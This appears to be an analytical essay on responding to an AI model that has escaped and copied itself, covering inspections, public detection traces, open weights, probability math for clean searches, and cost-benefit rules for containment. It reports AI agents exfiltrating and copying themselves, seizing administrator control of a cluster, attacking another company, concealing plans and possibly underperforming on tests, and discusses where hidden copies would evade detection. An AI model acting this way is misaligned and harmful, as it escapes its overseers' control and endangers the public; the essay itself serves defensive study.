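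Inspectors could also miss an escaped copy at a monitored facility. Their first task would be to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Running existing models would remain legal, so an escaped copy on a hacked server would look legal. Inspectors would have to check which model was running, for example by comparing a sample of its weights with those of the model the customer had declared. This would require access to commercially sensitive material, and Scher and colleagues already list leaks of such material among the risks of verification.

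Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. Its main purpose is to halt AI progress, which many people who worry about escapes would oppose. But some parts are useful without the rest. A government could register chips and allow short-notice inspections of suspicious data centres without restricting AI development.

### Public signs

People outside governments and AI companies can also watch for rogue systems. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied what such outsiders could find using open-source intelligence, the analysis of information that anyone can obtain. They interviewed 14 specialists, listed 12 kinds of trace and rated each for feasibility and value. The table shows five of these, and its last column gives a judgement about whether a hidden copy running on its own hardware would leave them.

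| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Would a hidden copy leave it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations that users post, showing an AI system manipulating or disobeying them | High | High | Only if it talks to people who post the conversation |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models for customers | Medium | High | No, unless it also uses somebody else's model |
| Unexpected connections, or copying across infrastructure | Low, or high with a regulator's access | High | Yes, while it spreads |
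| Leaked keys and odd changes in public code | High | Medium | Sometimes |
| Activity that continues for days at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low | Probably, but so does a lot of ordinary software |

Bollinger and colleagues call the traffic to AI providers the most reliable detection point currently available. They reason that a frontier-level agent has to send each step of its thinking through one of a small number of cloud companies. This is right for an agent that calls a model on its developer's servers, such as the escaped harness described earlier, which keeps using the original model from outside. But a copy that has its own weights and runs them on chips it controls doesn't have to send anything to an AI provider. If it rents those chips from a cloud company, responders again have to rely on that company's customer checks.

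They also say that weight theft is becoming less central, because capability increasingly depends on how much computing a model uses while it works. This is a good reason to expect a copy with few chips to achieve less, but a weaker reason to pay less attention to hidden copies, since a copy with 16 chips can still do a lot.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has shown that collecting public conversations can work on a large scale. Its Loss of Control Observatory analysed more than 183,000 conversations and found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour (about 0.4%) between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period. Wider use of agents and more people posting about incidents may explain some of the rise. The incidents involved ordinary AI products that their developers could switch off, so an analyst looking for an escaped copy would have to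 pick it out from hundreds of incidents involving systems that had not escaped.

Runaway agents have left public traces, such as the 18,000 messages that OpenAI's agents posted on a German wiki. Anyone could read them, but they were useful only once somebody thought to look there. Bollinger and colleagues accept that open sources can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that outsiders can see less when a system runs entirely on local machines. They published in June, before the Hugging Face attack, and noted that nobody had tested their methods on a confirmed case.

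The greatest advantage of this work may be its independence. A developer has reasons to play down an escape, and a government may want to keep quiet about one. Outside researchers could at least ask why a developer's account doesn't match what they have found.

### When the weights are already public

Many thousands of people have downloaded open-weight models such as those in the Qwen family. If such a model turned out to be dangerous, its developer could take down the download page but could not delete the copies on other people's drives. Responders couldn't use fingerprints to tell a rogue copy from a legitimate one, because the files would be identical. They also wouldn't see a terabyte leaving anyone's network, since an agent could download the model from a public website.

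This case already exists for weaker models. Nobody can recall Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in a third of its Palisade runs and takes up only 27 GB at one byte per parameter. The remaining options are to fix the security flaws it could exploit, limit how much compute a rogue copy could collect, and prosecute people who use it to commit crimes.

Publication does help defenders in one respect, because they can run the model themselves and find out what it does. METR has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement, but it couldn't question the OpenAI research model behind most of the July attack.

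How much effort to put into finding a hidden copy also depends on which models are publicly available. If anyone can download an equally capable model, removing the hidden copy hardly changes what criminals can do. The remaining reason to search for it is that an escaped model might continue with something nobody asked for, whereas a downloaded one mostly does what its user asks. How much that difference matters depends on how persistent and how misaligned the escaped system is, and responders may know very little about either.

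### Whether a copy becomes less dangerous with time

A frozen copy stays as capable as it was on the day it escaped, while defenders get better models. METR compared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with two trends, in which the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months or every four. If an escaped model could handle 12-hour tasks, the best models a year later would handle tasks of about 39 hours on the slower trend and 96 hours on the faster one. Defenders could use those models to find software flaws, examine suspicious accounts and repair systems before the old copy could attack them.

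Published models would also catch up with an escaped copy. If we assume they trail the best private models by four months, then for about four months an escaped copy of the best private model would have abilities that criminals couldn't download. After that, defenders would have to cope with many similarly capable systems anyway.

I find this argument fairly convincing for a single copy with little hardware, but it has two serious weaknesses.

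The copy might become more capable over time. It couldn't train a successor from scratch on 16 chips, but it could train itself further. A training run of 10^22 calculations, the level at which MIRI's agreement would start to require approval, would take 16 chips about 18 days. The copy could also write better tools for itself or hand some of its work to a newer published model. Limiting its compute would slow all of this but not prevent it.

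*The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that copying combined with adaptation creates evolutionary pressure. Copies that are better at avoiding detection and making money would replace the others. This would require enough copies that change themselves for the differences to matter, since identical files don't vary. Selection can also happen without any changes, because responders will usually find the most exposed copies first, and those that remain will be harder to find on average. A drop in discoveries could therefore mean that few copies remain, or only that the easy ones have been found.

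The other weakness is that the copy could act before defences improve. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a better model a year later would not have helped. Fixes also take a long time to reach vulnerable machines, so Conficker could spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already repaired. A much more capable AI system might do irreversible damage within days, and its later decline would then hardly matter.

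A copy that stays dormant avoids detection, but if it starts running after two years, defenders will have much better tools. The copy will also have access to much better hardware. If energy efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, the same work will need about 40% as much electricity by then, and the model may fit on fewer chips, so it could run in more places and be harder to notice.

A hidden copy of the best private model is probably most dangerous soon after it escapes, when few defenders have anything as capable. Emergency limits on renting large amounts of compute would be most useful in those first months, and easier to justify than in the third year of a search that had found nothing.

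## How much certainty is enough

A search that finds nothing makes a hidden copy less likely. How much less depends on how good the search was and how many places it couldn't reach. Responders can roughly estimate both, but they then have to decide what the remaining probability of a hidden copy justifies.

### What clean searches prove

The calculation needs four numbers:

- *p* is the probability that a hidden copy existed before the searches began.
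- *d* is the chance that one sweep finds the copy, if the copy is somewhere a sweep can reach.
- *c* is the share of possible copies that no sweep could find, for example because they are on drives nobody knows about.
- *n* is the number of sweeps that have found nothing.

If a copy exists, the probability that every sweep misses it is

*m* = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)^*n*

If no copy exists, we assume every sweep comes back clean. The residual probability after *n* clean sweeps is therefore

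*r* = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 20%, as in the earlier bad case, and each sweep has a 50% chance of finding a copy within reach. In 1,000 such incidents, 200 have a hidden copy and 800 don't. If sweeps can reach every copy, five sweeps miss about 6 of the 200, so a copy remains in about 6 of the 806 incidents with clean results, or 0.8%. If 10% of the copies are out of reach, five sweeps miss all 20 of those and about 6 of the other 180, so a copy remains in about 26 of the 826 incidents with clean results, or 3.1%.

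| Clean sweeps | Residual probability if every copy is within reach | Residual probability if 10% are out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| No limit | 0% | 2.4% |

The last column never falls below about 2.4%, however often responders repeat the search. After ten clean sweeps, an eleventh would have only about a 1 in 9,300 chance of finding a copy. That is a good reason to stop sweeping those machines, but the chance that a copy exists somewhere else is still about 2.4%.

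Responders can lower this floor by searching new places. If they cut the out-of-reach share from 10% to 2%, the floor drops to about 0.5%. Better records from before the incident could also have lowered it. If those records had supported a starting probability of 2% instead of 20%, the floor would be about 0.2%, even with 10% still out of reach. For dormant copies, 10% may be too low, because most of the world's drives belong to people whom nobody will ask to check them. If half the possible copies are out of reach, the floor is 11%.

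*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question. Uncertainty about a hidden copy is of the same kind, since the copy either exists or doesn't. But sweeping the same machines again won't settle it, because any remaining copies would be somewhere those sweeps don't cover.

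The formula also assumes that each sweep's chance of missing a copy is independent of the others. If all five use the same software and it can't recognise a compressed file, they will all miss a compressed copy. Five sweeps with different methods therefore give more assurance than five identical ones. The formula applies only when every sweep finds nothing. If a sweep finds a copy, responders know the weights got out, so further copies become more likely.

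### The case for destroying everything

If searching can't bring the probability to zero, a demand for certainty leads towards destroying every machine that could hold a copy. The argument has five premises:

1. A copy may exist.
2. Nobody can show that it doesn't.
3. One surviving copy is enough for a catastrophe.
4. Destroying the hardware would remove it.
5. Destruction would cost less than the expected loss from leaving the copy alone.

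None of the writers discussed here defends all five.

It is easy to agree that a copy may exist, because "may" covers both a 20% chance and one in a billion. If a one-in-a-billion chance is enough, the premise applies to every capable model ever trained, and the argument would justify destroying the world's computers today. Defenders can reasonably limit the argument to cases with real evidence, such as an agent known to have reached its own weights, but then they have to say how strong that evidence is and can no longer rely on mere possibility.

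Nobody can prove that no copy exists, just as nobody could give the Economic Development Administration the guarantee it wanted, but responders can show that a copy is unlikely. A defender of destruction might answer that an adversarial AI will favour hiding places that searchers can't reach. That is a good reason to set *c* higher for an adversarial system than for an accident, but responders still learn something from searching.

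People disagree most about whether one surviving copy is enough to cause a catastrophe. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a forum post, argues that the answer depends critically on what the AI is up against. A superintelligence facing only humans might wait and turn them against each other, but other AI systems might be able to stop it. A copy with two servers would also face defenders whose models improve every few months. But a copy can multiply, wait, or get help from a state or a criminal group. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that the 2026 incidents did no significant damage but that we can't count on this in future. It looks very doubtful that one copy of the models behind those incidents would be enough, but one copy of a system far more capable than anything its opponents have could be.

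Destruction would probably not remove the copy. A nuclear pulse does least harm to an unplugged drive, and replacing equipment works only if somebody collects the old drives. The premise is stronger if responders destroy the chips that can run the copy, because the file is harmless without them and responders needn't reach every drive. But people would then have to prevent anyone from making such chips for as long as one drive survived, so the plan would become permanent containment. Destroying the chips would also disable every AI system that might help the defenders. In the forum post's scenario, people have already shut down the AIs that might have competed with the rogue one.

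Gruetzemacher writes that rapidly shutting down critical infrastructure would almost certainly cause catastrophic damage. Officials would be accepting that damage to avoid a loss that might never happen. Defenders of a shutdown reply that extinction is so much worse than any other loss that even a small chance of it outweighs the damage. That reply requires a rule for comparing a small chance of extinction with nearly certain damage, which comes later in this section.

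The claim that destruction would remove the copy is the weakest of the five because it fails even if the AI is as dangerous as anyone fears.

### Prevention, resilience and ordinary security

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that responding after an escape is too late. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a smarter-than-human AI would have a strong incentive to conceal its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, it might already be running in a rogue state's data centre or as smaller copies on stolen computers. The page adds that companies that saw models planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each case, such as the model being too incompetent to succeed. If that reason is right, only a temporary lack of ability prevents an escape.

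The events of 2026 support part of this, since OpenAI's agents were attacking another company before OpenAI understood what was happening. But OpenAI later shut down the research model and paused other valuable work, so companies do sometimes take models offline. The agents also left behind tens of thousands of messages, far from the careful concealment that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

Their argument does not support destroying hardware afterwards. An AI that could plan around every other response would presumably plan around that one too. If they are right, the decisions that matter are those people make before building such a system.

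Gruetzemacher thinks few people have studied how to manage an escape because of the assumption, shared by Yudkowsky and Soares, that it can't be done. He accepts that some losses of control might be irreversible, but he wants to change the conditions in advance so that recovery from them would be possible, though extremely costly. Defenders would rely on physical and mathematical limits that the AI can't get around, so they wouldn't have to outsmart it. For example, robots could stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed a permission built into their hardware. Restarting a power plant after an emergency shutdown could require two people to identify themselves in person. A rogue AI would then have to use less certain methods, such as persuasion.

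These safeguards limit the harm a hidden copy can do, though they don't find it. Cutting a hidden copy's chance of causing a catastrophe tenfold lowers the overall danger as much as cutting the residual probability from 2.4% to 0.24%. No number of sweeps could achieve that second reduction in the example, which is the best argument for resilience.

However, physical barriers have failed before. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, reached an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection. Humans made Stuxnet, and a more capable AI might get past such barriers more easily. Building the safeguards would also take years, and a much more capable system might arrive before they were finished. Gruetzemacher admits it is unclear which organisation could manage the work.

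Vermeer is more worried that a nuclear pulse would cripple the computers, communications and power that people might need to fight the AI. He argues that this would be extremely counterproductive if the AI could recover. He is describing a rogue AI that officials already know exists. Responders who used a pulse when the residual probability of a hidden copy was 2.4% would do the same damage, with only about one-fortieth of the chance that there was anything to destroy.

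Narayanan and Kapoor class an AI escaping and copying itself as a misalignment risk, and they consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that the main defences are the same ones society needs against human attackers, such as better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure, with AI helping the defenders. This approach has the advantage of working whether or not a copy exists, because repairing a security flaw keeps out an escaped AI, a criminal using a downloaded model, and an ordinary hacker.

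Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) calls AI cyberattacks "the new normal" and says defenders need the most capable models. Hugging Face probably didn't qualify for the special access that some American companies have, so it turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Shutting down AI services everywhere would have taken away that help too.

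But one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main reasons for optimism doesn't apply to an escaped copy. They expect people to give a system access to consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable in less critical work. An escaped copy doesn't need permission, and OpenAI's agents took administrator control of a cluster without it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous behaviour to lead to immediate shutdown and redesign, but OpenAI restarted its tests in July two days after repairing a server.

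Other writers doubt that security can keep up. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) says laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape from their test environments. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent such escapes as agents become more capable. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a forecasting group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their claim that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. It also rejects the idea that superintelligence is impossible or meaningless. If superintelligence is possible, experience with human hackers is a much poorer guide to what one surviving copy could do.

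### Why capability matters most

A more capable system is more likely to get a copy out, better at hiding it, and more dangerous if the copy survives, so capability affects every number in the calculation. The table compares two hypothetical systems after the same five sweeps have found no copies.

| | Modest system | Far more capable system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability of a hidden copy (*p*) | 5% | 80% |
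| Chance that one sweep finds a copy within reach (*d*) | 70% | 10% |
| Share of copies out of reach (*c*) | 5% | 60% |
| Residual probability after five clean sweeps (*r*) | 0.3% | 77% |
| Chance that a surviving copy causes a catastrophe | 0.1% | 80% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | About 1 in 360,000 | About 62% |

Five clean sweeps remove nearly all the doubt about the modest system, so destroying a country's computers would be grossly disproportionate. For the other system, the same sweeps only lower the probability of a hidden copy from 80% to 77%, and it would be a serious mistake to find them reassuring. The overall danger from the two systems differs by a factor of more than 200,000, although the search results are identical.

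Much of the dispute between these writers therefore can't be settled by discussing search methods. Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind something like the first system, and Yudkowsky and Soares something beyond the second, so they could agree on the formula and still recommend opposite actions.

Investigators would probably learn more from testing the escaped model than from another sweep. If the developer has kept the original weights, they can measure how well the model breaks into computers, earns money and persuades people. They should be careful with the results, because a system might deliberately do badly. The model's aims also affect the risk, since a capable model that only wanted a high test score might do nothing further once the test was over.

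The answer can also change with time. 80,000 Hours thinks losing control of powerful AI systems could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. A response that was right for an escape in 2026 could be much too weak for one in 2030, unless defences improve as quickly as the systems do.

### When to stop paying for a measure

Responders can compare a measure's cost with the harm it is likely to prevent. They should continue the measure while

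*r* × *q* × *s* × *L* > *K*

Here *r* is the residual probability, *q* is the chance that a surviving copy causes a catastrophe, *s* is the share of that risk the measure removes, *L* is the loss in a catastrophe, and *K* is the cost of the measure.

If the residual probability that a copy survives is 2.4%, a surviving copy has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a measure halves that risk, the measure is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would cost more than about 8,000 times as much as the measure. In the earlier invented example, disconnecting a country's main cloud data centres for a week cost $50 billion, so the catastrophe would have to cost more than about $400 trillion, which is over three times what the world produces in a year. If a surviving copy were certain to cause a catastrophe, the catastrophe would have to cost only about 80 times as much as the measure.

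The same rule gives the residual probability below which each measure is no longer worthwhile. The next table assumes a loss of $100 trillion and a 1% chance that a surviving copy causes it. The measures' costs and effects are again invented.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth it while the residual probability is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking customers who rent large amounts of compute, for a year | $500 million | 20% | 0.25% |
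| Limiting network access for machines nobody has searched, for a year | $5 billion | 25% | 2% |
| Disconnecting the main cloud data centres for a week | $50 billion | 50% | 10% |
| Replacing a large part of the world's computing equipment | $50 trillion | 90% | Never worthwhile |

How much certainty is enough depends on the restriction. The week of disconnection is worthwhile at the start, when the probability of a hidden copy is 20%, but not after two clean sweeps have lowered it to 7.5%. Customer checks are still worthwhile when the probability reaches its floor of 2.4%. Responders could therefore lift the most expensive restrictions first and keep the cheap ones for years.

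Responders have to measure cost and effect over the same period. A week offline prevents harm during that week, but it reduces later harm only if searchers use the time to find something. Assuming that it removes 50% of the whole risk is therefore generous. Responders should also compare each measure with the next cheapest one, not just with doing nothing. If customer checks and network limits together would remove 40% of the risk, the much higher cost of disconnecting the data centres is justified only if removing another 10% is worth it.

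### How ecologists decide

People who eradicate invasive plants and animals have a similar problem because they can't inspect every square metre of ground. *Invasive species eradication*, a review of the methods, reports that managers typically declare success once the probability that the species is absent exceeds a threshold such as 95% or 99%. A 95% threshold means that about one in 20 similar programmes would miss survivors. According to the review, the rule's transparency is an advantage, but the choice of threshold is arbitrary.

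In the example with 10% of copies out of reach, four clean sweeps would satisfy the 95% rule. No number of sweeps would satisfy the 99% rule, because the residual probability never falls below 2.4%. An official who promised 99% certainty before lifting restrictions could not lift them by repeating that search.

*Optimal eradication* (Regan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2006) calls the idea of being sure that a species is gone "fanciful". It proposes that managers stop looking when the expected costs of continuing outweigh the expected benefits. Each further year of surveys costs money, but stopping too early risks letting the species spread again, so the paper calculates how many years of surveys without a sighting would minimize the expected total cost.

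They applied this to *Helenium amarum*, a North American weed that took 39 years to eradicate from Queensland, and found that the managers had been cautious about when to stop. *Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant* used both kinds of rule. It estimated how long it took for the probability that ants remained to fall to 5% or 1%, and calculated the stopping time with the lowest expected cost.

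The rule in the previous section uses the same reasoning as Regan and colleagues and has the same weakness. Rout, Salomon and McCarthy (2009), in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, point out that managers often struggle to estimate how easy a species is to detect and how long it persists. *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species* criticises both studies for not acknowledging uncertainty.

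This problem is much worse for hidden AI copies. Ecologists know roughly how often a survey finds the plant because they have surveys from years when it was still there, but nobody has a record of searches for escaped AI systems. Responders could improve their estimate by having a separate team place harmless test files on some machines before a sweep. If the sweep found 60 of 100 test files, 60% would be a fair first guess for *d*, though only for copies that resembled the test files and were stored in similar places.

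Waiting is also less informative than with weeds. Seeds in the soil eventually die, so after enough years without a sighting, managers can be fairly confident that a weed is gone. A file can last as long as somebody keeps moving it to new drives, even if that person doesn't know what it is. Managers can also usually start again if a weed comes back, whereas there might not be another chance after a catastrophe caused by AI.

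Even so, the explicit approach has a benefit that doesn't depend on good estimates. *Declaring eradication of invasive species* (2009) argues that, above all, the approach lets managers make transparent and justifiable decisions. An official who reconnects the data centres after an AI escape would have to state the probabilities behind the decision, which others could then challenge.

### When the loss is human extinction

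Money is a poor way to value extinction, so it helps to count lives instead. With the same inputs as before (2.4%, 1% and 50%) and a world population of about 8.2 billion, a containment measure would prevent about one million deaths on average, so it would be worthwhile only if it killed fewer people than that. If a surviving copy were certain to kill everyone, the figure would rise to about 100 million. A widespread emergency shutdown of power and production could easily kill more than that, so it might not be worthwhile even in that case.

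The result changes if the loss includes everyone who might live in the future. Suppose that number is 10 million billion (10^16). The expected gain would then be more than a trillion lives, and the rule would approve a measure that killed almost everyone alive today, as long as humanity recovered. If we treat extinction as an infinite loss, any measure passes no matter how much finite harm it does, so we can't use the rule to separate good measures from bad ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say that cost-benefit analysis with infinities tends to lead to absurd conclusions.

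The rule goes wrong here partly because it leaves out the chance that the response itself causes extinction. Call that chance *e*. The same enormous loss then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, leaving

*r* × *q* × *s* > *e*

In the example, the left side is about 1 in 8,200. If setting off 150 nuclear explosions had more than a 1 in 8,200 chance of leading to extinction, for instance through nuclear war, the explosions would make extinction more likely overall, however highly we valued future generations. Vermeer similarly writes that there is little good in removing one existential threat by causing another.

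The corrected rule doesn't remove the problem entirely, because it would still allow a measure that did almost any amount of harm if it had no chance of causing extinction. But perhaps every drastic measure carries some risk of extinction. Losing electricity and computing for a long time could start wars or leave people unable to deal with the next disaster, including a second escape.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise the more fundamental objection that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates therefore often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can be sure whether some policies help or harm.

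They are right about *q*, the chance that a surviving copy causes a catastrophe. Nobody has evidence that could reliably distinguish 1% from 10%. In the earlier table, raising *q* from 1% to 10% would lower the threshold for disconnecting the data centres from 10% to 1%, and the shutdown would then be worthwhile at the 2.4% floor. But officials who refuse to estimate *q* still have to keep the restrictions or lift them, and it is better to know which values of *q* would justify each choice.

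Their alternative is to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions are wrong. Customer checks are a good example, since they also hinder criminals who rent hardware with stolen cards. Destroying equipment is about the worst choice, because it can't be undone if the copy never existed. They also argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that ordered everyone to hand over their computers because of a 2.4% estimate would struggle to meet that standard.

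### False alarms and missed copies

Most suspected escapes will probably turn out to be something else, such as a faulty log or a test that staff forgot about. Suppose ten of 1,000 suspected escapes involve a real hidden copy, and a rule triggers a shutdown in nine of those ten cases and in 5% of the other 990. The rule would cause about 59 shutdowns, about 50 of them unnecessary. At $50 billion each, the unnecessary shutdowns would cost about $2.5 trillion.

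Officials could demand stronger evidence. Suppose a stricter rule triggers a shutdown in only five of the false cases and six of the ten real ones. It avoids 45 unnecessary shutdowns, saving about $2.25 trillion, but misses three more copies. The stricter rule is therefore better if a shutdown would prevent less than about $750 billion in expected harm per missed copy. With a $100 trillion loss, a 1% chance of catastrophe and a shutdown that removes half the risk, that figure is $500 billion, so the stricter rule is better. At a 2% chance of catastrophe it would be worse, so a small disagreement about capability is again enough to reverse the decision.

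False alarms also do harm not counted in these sums. After several unnecessary shutdowns, data centre operators would be slower to obey a necessary one. OpenAI's staff decided that the alert in June was no reason to stop the test, even though they had not been worn down by repeated shutdowns. Somebody could also fake the signs of an escape to get a competitor's or another country's computers switched off.

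The danger is greatest when nobody is available to check. Gruetzemacher suggests that if responders can't reach the people who control critical infrastructure, they may need protocols for going ahead with the most extreme shutdown without orders. A rogue AI might indeed cut communications first, but a storm or an ordinary cyberattack could cut them too, and a protocol that treated these cases alike could make an ordinary outage catastrophic. Any such protocol would need evidence of the AI itself from more than one independent source, not just a loss of contact with the people in charge.

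It makes sense to accept many false alarms for small, reversible measures. Pausing a cluster of 10,000 chips for an hour costs about $30,000 at $3 per chip. Fifty unnecessary pauses would cost $1.5 million, and each would give investigators an hour to look at the logs before anyone had to consider a more drastic measure.
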